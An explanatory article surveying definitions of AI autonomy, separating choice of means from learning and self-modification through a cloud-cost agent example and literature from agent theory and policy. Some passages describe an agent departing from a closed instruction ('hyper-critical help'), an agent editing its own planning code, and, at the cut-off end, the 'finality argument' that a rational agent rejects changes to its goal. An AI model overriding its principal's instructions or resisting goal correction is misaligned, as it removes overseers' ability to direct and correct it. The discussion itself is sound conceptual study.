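# AI autonomy as the independent choice of means, and how it differs from learning and self-modification

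## What does it mean for an AI system to choose its own means?

An AI agent is a software system that acts in an environment, such as a web browser or a company's computer network, to bring about a result. Most current agents combine a large language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text, with a harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools, memory and instructions. An agent's goal is the result it should bring about. Its means are the plan, methods, tools and intermediate steps it uses to pursue that goal. Its principal is the person, organisation or system that sets the goal and on whose behalf the agent acts.

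An agent has autonomy of means to the degree that it decides, without intervention, how to pursue the goal it was given. Writers on AI also use "autonomy" to mean learning without human direction, or self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, parameters or structure. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

### The cloud bill

Suppose a company pays $50,000 a month to rent servers and storage from a cloud provider. It instructs an agent to cut the bill to $40,000. The agent can take four measures.

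| Measure | Monthly saving | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old snapshots (stored copies of disks) | $4,000 | The old copies |
| Shrink idle servers | $5,000 | Spare capacity |
| Sign a one-year contract with the provider | $6,000 | The freedom to leave for a year |
| Switch off backups | $10,000 | Recovery after a loss of data |

Each of the four measures can be included or left out, which gives 16 possible plans. Switching off the backups saves $10,000 by itself, so all eight plans that include it reach the target. Of the eight that keep the backups, three reach it: snapshots and contract ($10,000), servers and contract ($11,000), and snapshots, servers and contract ($15,000). So 11 plans reach the target and five fall short, of which the closest is snapshots and servers at $9,000.

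The company has set the goal but not the plan, so the agent picks one of the 11 plans. Even the two that come to exactly $40,000 differ: one only switches off the backups, while the other deletes snapshots and signs the contract. Every plan either binds the company for a year or leaves it without backups, so whoever picks one is making a decision that matters.

The company practised open delegation here: it stated the result it wanted and left the plan to the agent. If it had written "delete the old snapshots and sign the contract", that would have been closed delegation, because the agent would have been carrying out the company's plan. The bill would be $40,000 in both cases, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone how much autonomy the agent had.

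*Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) defines an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which no other agent intervenes in deciding how to pursue it. The paper distinguishes such intervention from changes to the agent's environment or beliefs. A colleague who deletes the snapshots before the agent starts work changes its environment, and one who tells it that the provider has withdrawn the contract discount changes its beliefs. Neither lowers the agent's autonomy under this definition. An order to leave the backups alone, which cuts the 11 plans to three, does lower it, because the colleague who gives the order has taken part in deciding how the agent pursues the goal.

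The kinds of influence overlap more than the definition suggests. A false report about the discount removes seven of the 11 plans without an order from anyone, and the remaining four all switch off the backups. Barber and Martin classify each interaction by its main effect, but they concede that it is hard to trace a change inside an agent to a particular intervention, especially when the observer does not know how the agent works internally.

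Barber and Martin's definition also applies to each goal separately. They argue that people disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous because they have different goals in mind. The thermostat keeps the temperature in range by itself, but it does not choose the temperature. Similarly, the cloud-bill agent has wide freedom over its plan but does not set the $40,000 figure. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) takes a similar view of large populations of agents, allowing a user to supply the high-level goal as long as the agents remain the main decision-makers.

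### The same agent, learning and rewriting itself

Suppose next that the agent receives a record of last quarter's results. Shrinking the servers saved less than forecast because staff had to enlarge some of them again at the end of each month. A training procedure written by the company's engineers uses this record to adjust the numbers inside the model, and afterwards the agent rates shrinking the servers lower. The agent has learned, but its freedom to choose the plan hasn't changed. The company could give the improved agent the same open instruction, or use it only to forecast savings and let the finance department choose the plan.

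Now suppose that the agent's harness contains a planning routine that goes down the list of measures from the largest saving to the smallest and stops once the total reaches the target. Switching off the backups saves the most and is enough on its own, so the routine returns that plan. The agent then adds a line to the routine's code to skip any measure that leaves the company without backups. The routine now starts with the contract, adds the servers, and stops at $11,000. Nobody has retrained the model, and the goal is still $40,000. The edit is self-modification because the agent changed part of the machinery it plans with, whereas the same edit by an engineer would have been ordinary maintenance.

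### The difference in symbols

A short notation makes it possible to say exactly what changes in each case. The choice of means is

a ~ π_θ(a | h, g)

Here *a* is the next action, such as "sign the contract", and *g* is the goal as stored in the system, a monthly bill of at most $40,000. The history *h* is the information the system has so far, which includes its instructions, what it has read in the company's account, and the results of its earlier steps. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. The policy, π (pi), is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. The vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means "drawn from". The system draws its next action from the probabilities that its policy, with its present parameters, gives to the possible actions in view of the history and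 the goal. The result is added to the history and the system draws again, so repeated draws produce a plan of many steps.

The notation also covers systems that involve no chance, whose policy gives one action a probability of 1. It even covers a machine that always does the same thing, whatever *h* contains. The formula describes how any system acts, but autonomy of means requires two further conditions: more than one course of action would serve *g*, and no other agent decides which one the system takes. *g* is to the right of the bar, among the things the system takes as given when it acts.

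Learning is

θ' = U(θ, h)

where θ' (read "theta prime") stands for the new parameters and *U* is the update rule, the procedure that takes the old parameters and the history and returns the new ones. In the cloud-bill case *U* is the engineers' training procedure and *h* includes last quarter's results. The parameters change while *U* stays as it was. An agent with frozen parameters, meaning parameters that no longer change, can still act differently in April than in January, because its notes from the first quarter are now part of *h*. Many people would call that learning as well, but in this notation it is a longer history fed to the same policy.

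Self-modification changes things that the two expressions above treat as fixed, so no single equation describes it. A system modifies itself when it alters the training procedure *U*, the program behind π, or the stored *g*. The edited planning routine is part of the program behind π. Rewriting the training procedure to ignore quarters with a server failure would alter *U*, and replacing the stored $40,000 with $45,000 would alter *g*. Writing new values into θ by some route other than *U* is also self-modification.

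Some formal treatments do not make these distinctions. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz describe a robot's algorithm as a single mapping from sensor readings and the contents of memory to new contents of memory and commands for the robot's moving parts. They allow the algorithm to be "possibly self-modifying". This compact description covers nearly any machine, but it represents both a new plan and a lesson from experience as new contents of memory, so telling them apart requires a finer notation.

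### Each property on its own

A simple route planner in a car chooses its own means, but it doesn't learn or modify itself. The driver enters a destination, and the program compares many possible routes and picks one. If an accident closes a road, it finds another route. Its code and settings are fixed, so it plans the same way after a thousand journeys as it did on the first.

A spam filter learns when users mark messages as junk and its operator retrains it on those labels. Retraining adjusts the filter's parameters, and the filter may come to recognise a kind of fraud that did not exist when engineers built it. But it always handles a message the same way, by computing a score and filing the message in one of two places. It makes no plans and does not modify its own training procedure.

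Self-modification by itself is common in ordinary software. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine instructions while the program runs. It counts how often each part runs and replaces the busiest parts with faster versions. The compiler's own rules never change, but the running system, which includes the compiler, has replaced some of the instructions it executes. The new instructions must produce the same results as the old ones, so the system gains neither new goals nor a new way of pursuing them. The counts are usually lost when the program closes.

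Recent attempts to define the terms separate at least learning from autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways of evaluating agents along five dimensions, including "autonomy" and "learning and adaptation". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also lists level of autonomy and degree of adaptiveness as two separate features by which policymakers could distinguish systems. The separation is hard to maintain, however. Lassiter and Bent place planning, including breaking a task into sub-tasks, under learning and adaptation, even though planning is the core of choosing means and the route planner does it without learning anything.

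An older usage makes learning part of the meaning of autonomy. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that standard, the spam filter has somewhat more autonomy than the route planner, which has little no matter how many routes it weighs.

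### Automation and autonomy

A machine can work for years without help and still make no decisions. Goodrich and colleagues use a toaster to explain the difference between automation and autonomy. A simple toaster heats every slice for the same time, whatever the bread and however burnt the result. This is automation, a fixed pattern of action that runs whether or not it has the desired effect. A toaster that senses how brown the bread is and stops at the right moment is a step towards autonomy, because its behaviour depends on the state of the world.

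A script that deletes old snapshots and shrinks idle servers on the first of every month needs no supervision, but it doesn't choose its own means of cutting the cloud bill. If it saves $9,000 and leaves the bill at $41,000, it stops there whether or not that meets the goal, because it doesn't compare the result with the goal and has no other measure to try.

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, drew the same line in its study of autonomy. It classed systems as automated if they follow prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" based on its understanding of the world, itself and the situation. Taken literally, the criterion about rules would exclude too much, since every computer program follows rules. The route planner follows its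 search procedure exactly, but that procedure does not fix the route in advance. The useful test is therefore whether the rules fix the steps or only the way of finding them.

Automated systems can act quickly and at large scale without being autonomous. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* gives the example of trading programs on financial exchanges, which interact in great numbers and pursue their firms' profit. The programs rigidly execute strategies that the firms chose and programmed in advance, so the paper counts the firms, not the programs, as the members of whatever society exists there.

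Developers of language-model systems face this distinction when they choose a design. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers, defines a workflow as a system in which predefined code determines the order in which models and tools run, and an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow for the cloud bill might have the model summarise the account, list idle servers and write a message to the engineers, always in that order. Even if the model does each of these jobs very well, the programmer has chosen the means.

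The thermostat is a borderline case. Goodrich and colleagues consider it autonomous in that it needs no human input to do its job, but not in the sense of being capable of many interesting behaviours. The Defense Science Board concedes that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes speaks of autonomous capabilities instead of autonomous systems. Both remarks suggest that autonomy is a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed several scales for it.

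### Picking from a menu and composing a plan

So far the cloud-bill agent has chosen among measures that somebody could have listed for it. The company could write out all 16 combinations, cross out those it disliked, and let the agent pick from the rest. A more capable agent would also come up with measures that nobody had listed. It might notice that the test servers run all night when no one is using them, write a small program that shuts them down at seven in the evening, and check the next morning that nothing has broken. The figure of 11 plans out of 16 would then be meaningless, because the number of possible plans has no known limit.

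Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where a developer can't predict how many steps the work will need or write down a fixed path. Its guide also describes designs between a fixed path and a free agent. In "routing", a model classifies a request and the surrounding code sends it down one of several prepared paths, so the model's choice is limited to those paths. In the "orchestrator-workers" design, a central model divides a task into sub-tasks that no programmer defined beforehand and hands them to other models. Anthropic still classes this design as a workflow, although the central model makes much of the plan, so a product's label is a poor guide to how much of the planning the model does.

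Whether a system picks its means from a menu or composes them depends partly on the size of the menu items. A navigation app offers the driver a menu of three finished routes, but the program built those routes from thousands of short stretches of road, each an item on a fixed map. An agent that can type any command into a company's computers has, in one sense, only the keys on a keyboard to choose from at each moment, yet it can combine them into plans that no one has thought of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the outer limit of such composition the "action space", meaning what an agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. If the company removes the agent's permission to change backup settings, the action space shrinks for both composed and listed plans.

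Chan and colleagues illustrate the step from picking to composing with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, decides which papers matter, reads them and assembles the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and looks through the related work itself. The user no longer specifies which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to. Chan and colleagues call the underlying property underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without being told concretely how. This is very nearly autonomy of means, but they count it as part of agency.

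### Agency and autonomy

In ordinary speech, agency is the ability to act and to affect what happens. Many authors do not distinguish it from autonomy, sometimes for good reason. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people attribute causality to AI systems, treats the two terms as "almost interchangeable" because the experiments vary only the autonomy component of agency and hold the system's efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. More autonomy therefore means more agency in these experiments, but this does not hold in settings where the other components also vary.

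Writers who distinguish agency from autonomy mostly use autonomy to mean the absence of a supervising human. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, warns against confusing agentic behaviour, in which a system pursues an objective by manipulating its environment, with autonomy, in which it is free to act without full human supervision. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly defines agency as the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals, and describes an agent as having low autonomy if it pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints.

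Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By these definitions, an agent can have much of one and little of the other. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Chan and colleagues similarly describe factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because they run for long periods without an operator and do only what the production line requires.

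Under these definitions, neither word is equivalent to the choice of means. The monthly script that deletes snapshots would score high on autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, because no user is involved, but it chooses nothing. An agent that devises the night-time shutdown of the test servers and then waits for an engineer to approve each step would score low, although the plan is entirely its own. Approval reduces autonomy of means somewhat, because an engineer who can refuse takes part in the decision, but much less than dictating the steps would. The same distinction appears in the definitions of an agent that Lassiter and Bent quote from the leading AI companies. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model keeps control over how it accomplishes them.

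*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous only when no principal retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. An agent that received its goals from its maker is autonomous from its first step if the maker has given up all authority over it. The paper treats the ability to run without help as a separate property, operational self-sufficiency, which an agent under somebody's authority can also have. The cloud-bill agent would not be autonomous on this definition, even if it invented every step of its plan and nobody looked at the account for a year, because the company could still stop it.

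## Where does this definition of autonomy come from?

By the end of the 1950s, computer scientists had written programs that worked out for themselves how to reach a goal. Definitions of autonomy based on this idea came later, largely from researchers who studied software agents in the 1990s. They asked whose goal a program was pursuing and who else helped decide its plan.

### Means-ends analysis

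Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which was meant to solve problems in many fields with a single method. The method is means-ends analysis. The user supplies a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators, which are actions that change the state. Most operators have preconditions, and a table lists which operators reduce which kinds of difference. The program then runs a loop:

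1. Compare the current state with the goal. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Choose an operator that the table lists for that difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1. If they don't, make the missing precondition a subgoal and run the same loop on the subgoal first.

Suppose a program of this kind has to cut the $50,000 cloud bill to $40,000. Signing the one-year contract would save $6,000, but the finance department has to approve it and wants a forecast of next year's usage first.

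| Step | Current goal or subgoal | Difference | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bill of $40,000 | $10,000 too high | Sign the contract | Blocked, no approval |
| 2 | Approval | None yet | Send finance a request | Blocked, no forecast |
| 3 | Forecast | None yet | Compile one from the account records | Forecast ready |
| 4 | Approval | None yet | Send finance a request | Approved |
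| 5 | Bill of $40,000 | $10,000 too high | Sign the contract | Bill falls to $44,000 |
| 6 | Bill of $40,000 | $4,000 too high | Delete the old snapshots | Bill falls to $40,000 |

Nobody told the program to compile a forecast. It found that step by working backwards from the contract, without learning anything or changing its own code. Its freedom is still narrow, because people wrote the operators and the table, and the program can only build its sequence from the steps they listed.

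GPS solved problems in several fields but proved less useful than its makers had hoped. *Problems with GPS*, a page of notes from the University of Texas, gives four reasons. The program had to store a complete description of the world at each step, which restricted it to small problems. The difference between the current state and the goal can be a poor guide to action. For example, the goal of checkmate doesn't help a chess player decide how to open the game. Achieving a subgoal can undo a higher goal and make the program loop. And people often want several things at once, such as to climb Mount Everest and survive.

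The Everest problem also affects the cloud bill. If the goal state includes only the bill, the operator that best reduces the difference is switching off the backups, which closes the whole $10,000 gap in one step. The company also wants to keep its data, but the program's goal doesn't include that.

### Intentions as commitments to a plan

An agent in a changing world also has to decide when to stop weighing plans and start carrying one out. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a way of building agents that addresses this decision, and it is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on human planning. In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, Huber explains that beliefs are the agent's view of the current state of the world, desires are its goals, and an intention is a commitment to a particular means, or plan, for reaching a goal.

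An agent that wants a bill of $40,000 could satisfy that desire with any of the 11 plans that reach the target, but it has an intention only once it has settled on one. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi divides an intention into the intention *that* something be the case and the intention *to do* something about it. The cloud-bill agent intends that the bill be $40,000 and intends to sign the contract and delete the snapshots. The company supplies only the "intention that" under open delegation and both parts under closed delegation.

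Huber's own system, JAM, shows how a program forms an intention. JAM has a library of plans, each of which states the goal it serves, the conditions under which it applies and the steps to carry out. In simplified form, each cycle of the program computes

options = generate(beliefs, goals, plans)

intention = the option with the highest utility

Utility is a number that measures how much a course of action is worth. Suppose the library holds three plans for lowering the bill: signing the contract (utility 8), shrinking the servers (6) and deleting the snapshots (3). The contract plan applies only if the provider offers a discount. If the agent believes the provider has withdrawn the discount, it excludes the contract plan from its options and commits to shrinking the servers.

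JAM adds the chosen plan to its current intentions and sorts them by utility on every cycle, so a more valuable task can go ahead of one already under way. A plan may also set subgoals, and JAM then lists and chooses plans for those in turn. This is the same nesting as in means-ends analysis, but with a library of ready-made plans instead of single operators. Programmers write the initial library in a text file, and a running plan can add more plans to it.

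The choice of means is easier to locate in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture than in the General Problem Solver (GPS). In JAM, a BDI architecture, a plan becomes an intention at an identifiable moment, so an observer can ask whether the agent chose the plan through its own reasoning or someone else chose it.

### Autonomous from whom, and for which goal?

Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation, so calling an agent "autonomous" is incomplete without saying from whom. He later added that autonomy also depends on the goal and the context. A complete statement therefore has the form "agent X is autonomous from Y, for goal G, in context C."

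The cloud-bill agent may be autonomous from the finance department when it deletes snapshots in an ordinary month, but not in the last week of the quarter, when finance approves every change. It is never autonomous from the cloud provider with respect to the contract, because the provider decides whether to offer one. Two people could disagree about whether this agent is autonomous simply because they have different values of Y or C in mind.

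Castelfranchi also considers cases where Y is the environment rather than a person or another agent. A stone moves when something pushes it, and a simple reflex produces the same response to the same stimulus each time. An agent with goals compares what it perceives with its goals and acts only if the two differ, so the same stimulus can affect two agents with different goals differently. For example, a $40,000 bill prompts an agent with a target of $35,000 to act, but not one with a target of $40,000.

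Castelfranchi divides autonomy from other agents, which he calls social autonomy, into executive and motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy chooses the means to a goal that may have come from someone else, while one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. He regards motivational autonomy as the complete form, so in his view the cloud-bill agent would have only partial autonomy.

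His 1995 paper also describes an architecture with a "double filter" that protects an agent from influence. As Huber summarises it, the agent reasons about incoming information before accepting it as a belief, and other agents can change its goals only by changing its beliefs. The protection of beliefs rests partly on what Castelfranchi calls Pascal's law, which holds that promises and threats cannot change what somebody believes. An offer of $100 might persuade a colleague to sign the contract, but it won't convince her that the contract is cheap.

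Huber turned the filters into a measure of autonomy by counting the layers of reasoning and representation between outside influences and an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and library of plans. If there are several routes in, he uses the shortest. The count ranges from zero, where outsiders can write directly into the agent, to infinity, where nothing gets through, which Huber expects would make the agent "completely sociopathic". Treating intentions separately is useful because an agent could guard its goals carefully and still accept any plan that arrives in a message. The count itself is cruder because it includes every stage of a vision system's image processing, so a camera with a long chain of filters raises the agent's score even if the agent never questions what it sees.

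### Delegating a task

Autonomy looks different from the side of the person who hands over the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a paper from a 1999 symposium at Stanford, derive an agent's autonomy from the way its principal delegates. They call the principal the client and the agent the contractor. They define a task as a pair:

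τ = (α, g)

Here τ (tau) is the task, α (alpha) is an action and *g* is the state of the world that the action should bring about. A client who delegates an action always delegates some result too, and a client who delegates a result always delegates at least one action, even without knowing what it will be.

In closed delegation, the client specifies both the action α and the goal *g*. In open delegation, the client specifies only *g*, or an action so abstract that the contractor must work out the details. Many instructions fall between the two. "Move the old snapshots to cheaper storage" names an action but leaves the contractor to decide which snapshots count as old and which storage to use.

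An instruction can also leave the timing open. A contractor told to shut the test servers down "when it makes sense", rather than "at seven", has to decide what condition should trigger the shutdown and when that condition is met.

When a client delegates openly, the contractor must not only do the work but also search for a plan, apply it and perhaps choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these additional steps meta-actions because they are actions about other actions. They say that a contractor has discretion over a task when the client has left some decision about it to the contractor.

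Clients may delegate openly to save time or because they lack the skill to make a plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on the client's ignorance of local conditions. Often nobody can specify the whole task in advance, because part of the plan depends on facts that only the contractor will have, and only when the time comes. Suppose the company wants its idle servers shrunk. The set of idle servers changes from hour to hour, so a list that a manager writes on Monday will be wrong by Tuesday. The manager has to ask for the result and let the agent find the servers. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore treat autonomy in agents as a necessity in such settings. They also argue that delegating to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions.

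The argument justifies freedom only over the details a client cannot know in advance. A manager who doesn't yet know which servers will be idle on Tuesday has to leave that detail open, but can still require today that the backups stay on.

Anyone who later wants to understand a plan carried out through open delegation may also find that no one knows all of it. This can happen when a client divides a project among several contractors and leaves each part open. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that at least one agent will know each part, but the client may know none of the details and a contractor may know nothing of the other parts.

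The client must also decide whether to check the result itself, leave that to the contractor, assign it to a third agent, or skip the check. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that a contractor's autonomy grows as the client specifies less of the task, gives up more of the checking, or delegates more decisions.

The paper uses "executive autonomy" more narrowly than Castelfranchi's other work does. Here it means that the contractor may decide only how to execute a plan that the client has fully specified. "Planning autonomy" means that the contractor may choose its own plan for the delegated goal, and "goal autonomy" means that it may have goals of its own. In the two-way split, executive autonomy also includes the freedom to choose a plan.

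### From literal help to hyper-critical help

A contractor may do more or less than the client asked, or something else. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. Suppose the company gives the agent a closed instruction to delete the old snapshots and sign the contract, so that the bill falls to $40,000. The agent could respond at any of these levels.

| Level | What the contractor does | Example |
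|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client delegated | Deletes the snapshots and signs the contract. The bill is $40,000. |
| Overhelp | More than the client delegated, without changing the client's plan | Does both and also shrinks the idle servers. The bill is $35,000. |
| Critical help | Achieves the result but changes the plan | Finds that the lawyers need the old snapshots, keeps them, and shrinks the servers instead. With the contract, the bill is $39,000. |
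| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and also goes beyond the request | Makes the same substitution and sets up an alert that warns finance whenever spending rises. |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, and neither follows the plan nor fully achieves the result | Discovers that another department plans to change provider in the spring, so it doesn't sign. It deletes the snapshots and shrinks the servers. The bill is $41,000. |

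In four of the five cases the agent departs from a closed instruction, so the client's wording doesn't settle how much autonomy the agent exercises. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a good collaborator can expand the delegation it received, or restrict it when it lacks the necessary competence or knowledge. To do so helpfully, it must recognise the client's goals and interests and reason about them. For example, the hyper-critical agent in the table needs to know that the company values its freedom to leave, although nobody mentioned it.

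An agent becomes less predictable as it becomes more able to solve problems and choose between alternatives, so it is more likely to return something other than what the client expected. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disputes "collaborative conflicts", since the contractor means to help. Some arise because the contractor's change interferes with the rest of the client's plan. For example, if an engineer had already arranged to move the servers the next day, shrinking them wastes the work. Others arise because the client doubts that the new action will have the effect the contractor expects. A client may also object that the contractor has no standing to change the task, even if the change is an improvement.

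The paper deliberately leaves out agents with goals of their own. All five levels assume a contractor trying to serve its client, so they describe differences in initiative and competence, not loyalty.

### Freedom from intervention

Barber and Martin reached their definition by narrowing the common view that an autonomous agent is one free from human intervention, oversight and control. In a system of many agents, a human may be far removed from what any one of them does, so they extended the condition to cover intervention by any other agent. They then required that the agent actively use its capabilities to pursue goals, because otherwise an idle program that nobody interfered with would qualify.

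The definition was still too strict, since no agent is free from every kind of intervention. Barber and Martin therefore extended an argument of Castelfranchi's and set aside two of their three kinds of intervention, those in the agent's environment and in its beliefs. They treated freedom from the third kind, control over the agent's decisions, as the primary dimension of autonomy. An order can involve all three. When a team leader assigns a task, the message slightly alters the environment, and the recipient comes to believe that the leader wants the task done. Barber and Martin still count the order as control because its main effect is to give the recipient a new goal, which a leader with authority can do without persuading the recipient that the task is worth doing.

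At that stage an agent was either autonomous or not. Finally, they made autonomy a matter of degree and assessed it separately for each goal, as in their example of the thermostat. They argue that people who agree on how autonomous the thermostat is for each of its goals can disagree only about how much each goal should count in an overall verdict.

Barber and Martin's definition differs from Falcone and Castelfranchi's account on whether checking an agent's work makes it less autonomous. Suppose that a company reads a log of its agent's actions every evening but never acts on it. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, the company has kept the checking for itself, so the agent is less autonomous than one that nobody checks. Barber and Martin dropped the words "oversight" and "control" from their definition because they argued that any oversight somebody could act on would involve intervening in the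 agent's decisions. On their definition, reading the log doesn't affect the agent's autonomy until the company uses it to tell the agent what to do. Their definition fits autonomy of means more closely, because someone who only reads the log takes no part in choosing the plan. But it may not account for an agent that chooses more cautiously because it expects someone to read the log.

Barber and Martin wrote for systems in which groups of agents form and dissolve, so they also wanted autonomy to be adjustable while a system runs. Their agents can change who makes the decisions about a goal and who must carry them out. An agent could plan alone, then share the decision with two others, then take orders, with a different degree of autonomy each time and no change in its abilities.

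### From agent theory to policy

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study uses a similar test for autonomy, which is whether a system can compose courses of action and select among them. The study describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. This is close to Falcone and Castelfranchi's open delegation, with authority and limits made explicit. The study may not have drawn directly on their work, since it refers readers to a different source for its definitions, a 2015 presentation by L. G. Shattuck at a workshop on the changing role of humans in air transport.

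The board's reasons for wanting autonomy overlap with the argument from ignorance of local conditions. It expected autonomy to ease operational problems such as intermittent communications, very large volumes of data and decisions that have to be made quickly. In each case, a commander who specified every step would do so too late or without the relevant facts. One system the study imagined would search large data sets for signs that a state was acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The people in charge would set the object of the search, and the system would choose the means, including which databases to search.

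The study also forecast that machines would be able to generate options and discard poor ones in the near term. It listed "goal definition" among abilities that might arrive only in the long term. The board could therefore recommend that the Department of Defense move faster on autonomy without proposing machines that set their own objectives. At the time, the vast majority of the department's robotic and unmanned systems were remotely controlled and would have failed the board's test.

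Chan and colleagues, who study the social harms of algorithms, took up the question in 2023. They wanted to counter the view, which they found in academic work on accountability, that developers fully control what their systems do. In their account, four characteristics make a system more agentic. One is underspecification, the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without being told how. The others are directness of impact, or how far the system's actions affect the world without a human in between; goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective; and long-term planning, in which its decisions depend on one another over time.

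They avoided "autonomy" as a heading because they thought the word combined several phenomena that they wanted to keep separate. They match it most closely to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other three. In their scheme, an agent that devises its own plan but waits for approval has much underspecification and little directness, while a script that runs unattended through steps a programmer wrote has little underspecification and much directness.

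Chan and colleagues connect their characteristics to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party acts on behalf of another. In this theory, as in Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, the principal does not tell the agent how to complete the task, and the two have different information. They also have different incentives, so an employee may prefer the plan that is easiest for him to the one that is best for the firm. Such conflicts are central to the economic model, though Falcone and Castelfranchi had set them aside.

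The criterion also shifts attention from permission to ability. Barber and Martin's definition depends on who actually takes part in deciding how the agent pursues its goal, while Chan and colleagues' criterion depends on what the system can accomplish without a specification. If the company gives the cloud-bill agent a closed instruction, the agent becomes less autonomous under Barber and Martin's definition but remains just as able to manage without instructions. The criterion also covers specifications by designers as well as users. Taken literally, it would give a spam filter quite a high score, since the filter's engineers never wrote down how to recognise junk mail and left training to produce the rule. But the filter doesn't choose a plan, and underspecification comes close to autonomy of means only when a course of action is left unspecified.

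### The range of goals as a rival criterion

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) instead measures an agent's autonomy by how rich a set of goals it can pursue. A car that can only keep to its lane has far less autonomy than one that can also overtake, cross intersections and handle complex traffic.

Sifakis divides goals into two kinds. Invariant goals are conditions that the agent must always maintain, such as never colliding with anything. Transient goals, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, end once the agent achieves them. To achieve a goal, the agent must make a plan that allows for changes outside its control, such as those caused by other drivers or the weather. GPS, described above, did not have to plan for such changes.

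The disagreement with the older definitions comes partly from the level of description. Overtaking a lorry is a goal for the software that steers the car and a means for the passenger who wants to reach the airport. Sifakis calls the mission the "why" and the goals the "how", and notes that different sets of goals can serve the same mission. A car that learns to overtake has therefore gained a new goal in his vocabulary and a new means of reaching the airport in Barber and Martin's. A car that becomes more autonomous by one criterion will usually become more autonomous by the other.

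The richness of a system's goals can differ from its autonomy of means when the system is specialised. A program that plans delivery routes has only one goal but a great deal of autonomy in pursuing it, because it may choose among millions of routes. A count of goals would still rank it below a household robot that can sweep, fetch and water plants, each in only one or two ways. The two measures also differ when a person takes part in the decisions. If the driver of a self-driving car must confirm every overtaking manoeuvre and choose every lane, the car can still pursue the same goals as before. Sifakis describes autonomous systems as working with little or no human intervention, but the richness of their goals doesn't measure that condition. Barber and Martin's definition does, and it would rate the car lower as soon as the driver began to choose the lanes.

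## Must an autonomous system also choose its own goals?

Sifakis measures autonomy by how many goals an agent can pursue, and Barber and Martin measure it by who takes part in deciding how the agent pursues its goals. Under both definitions, someone else can set the task. In much of philosophy, "autonomy" has a more demanding meaning, under which an agent that only works out how to carry out someone else's instructions isn't autonomous at all.

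### Giving oneself the law

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek for "self" and "law". The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant used it for the capacity to "give oneself the law", or to decide for oneself what principle to act on. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' usage weak by comparison. A self-driving car chooses its own response to each situation on the road, but its makers decided in advance that its purpose is to drive safely and efficiently to a destination. Totschnig reserves the term "full autonomy" for an agent that chooses its own goal, such as one that resolves to devote itself to knowledge or justice. He claims that an artificial agent could have this capacity in principle, not that anyone can build one today.

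Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy already required an agent to have goals of its own. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes weak autonomy, which is choosing the means to goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, which includes setting one's own goals and values. Totschnig mainly discusses whether an agent can change its final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake.

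### Why a rational agent might keep its goal

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have argued that a rational agent would never do this. Totschnig calls their reasoning the "finality argument":

1. A rational agent has a final goal, and it chooses between actions by predicting how well each would serve that goal.
2. Changing the final goal is itself an action, so the agent judges it in the same way, by the goal it has now.
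3. After the change the agent would work towards something else, which makes its present goal less likely to come about.
4. The agent therefore rejects the change.

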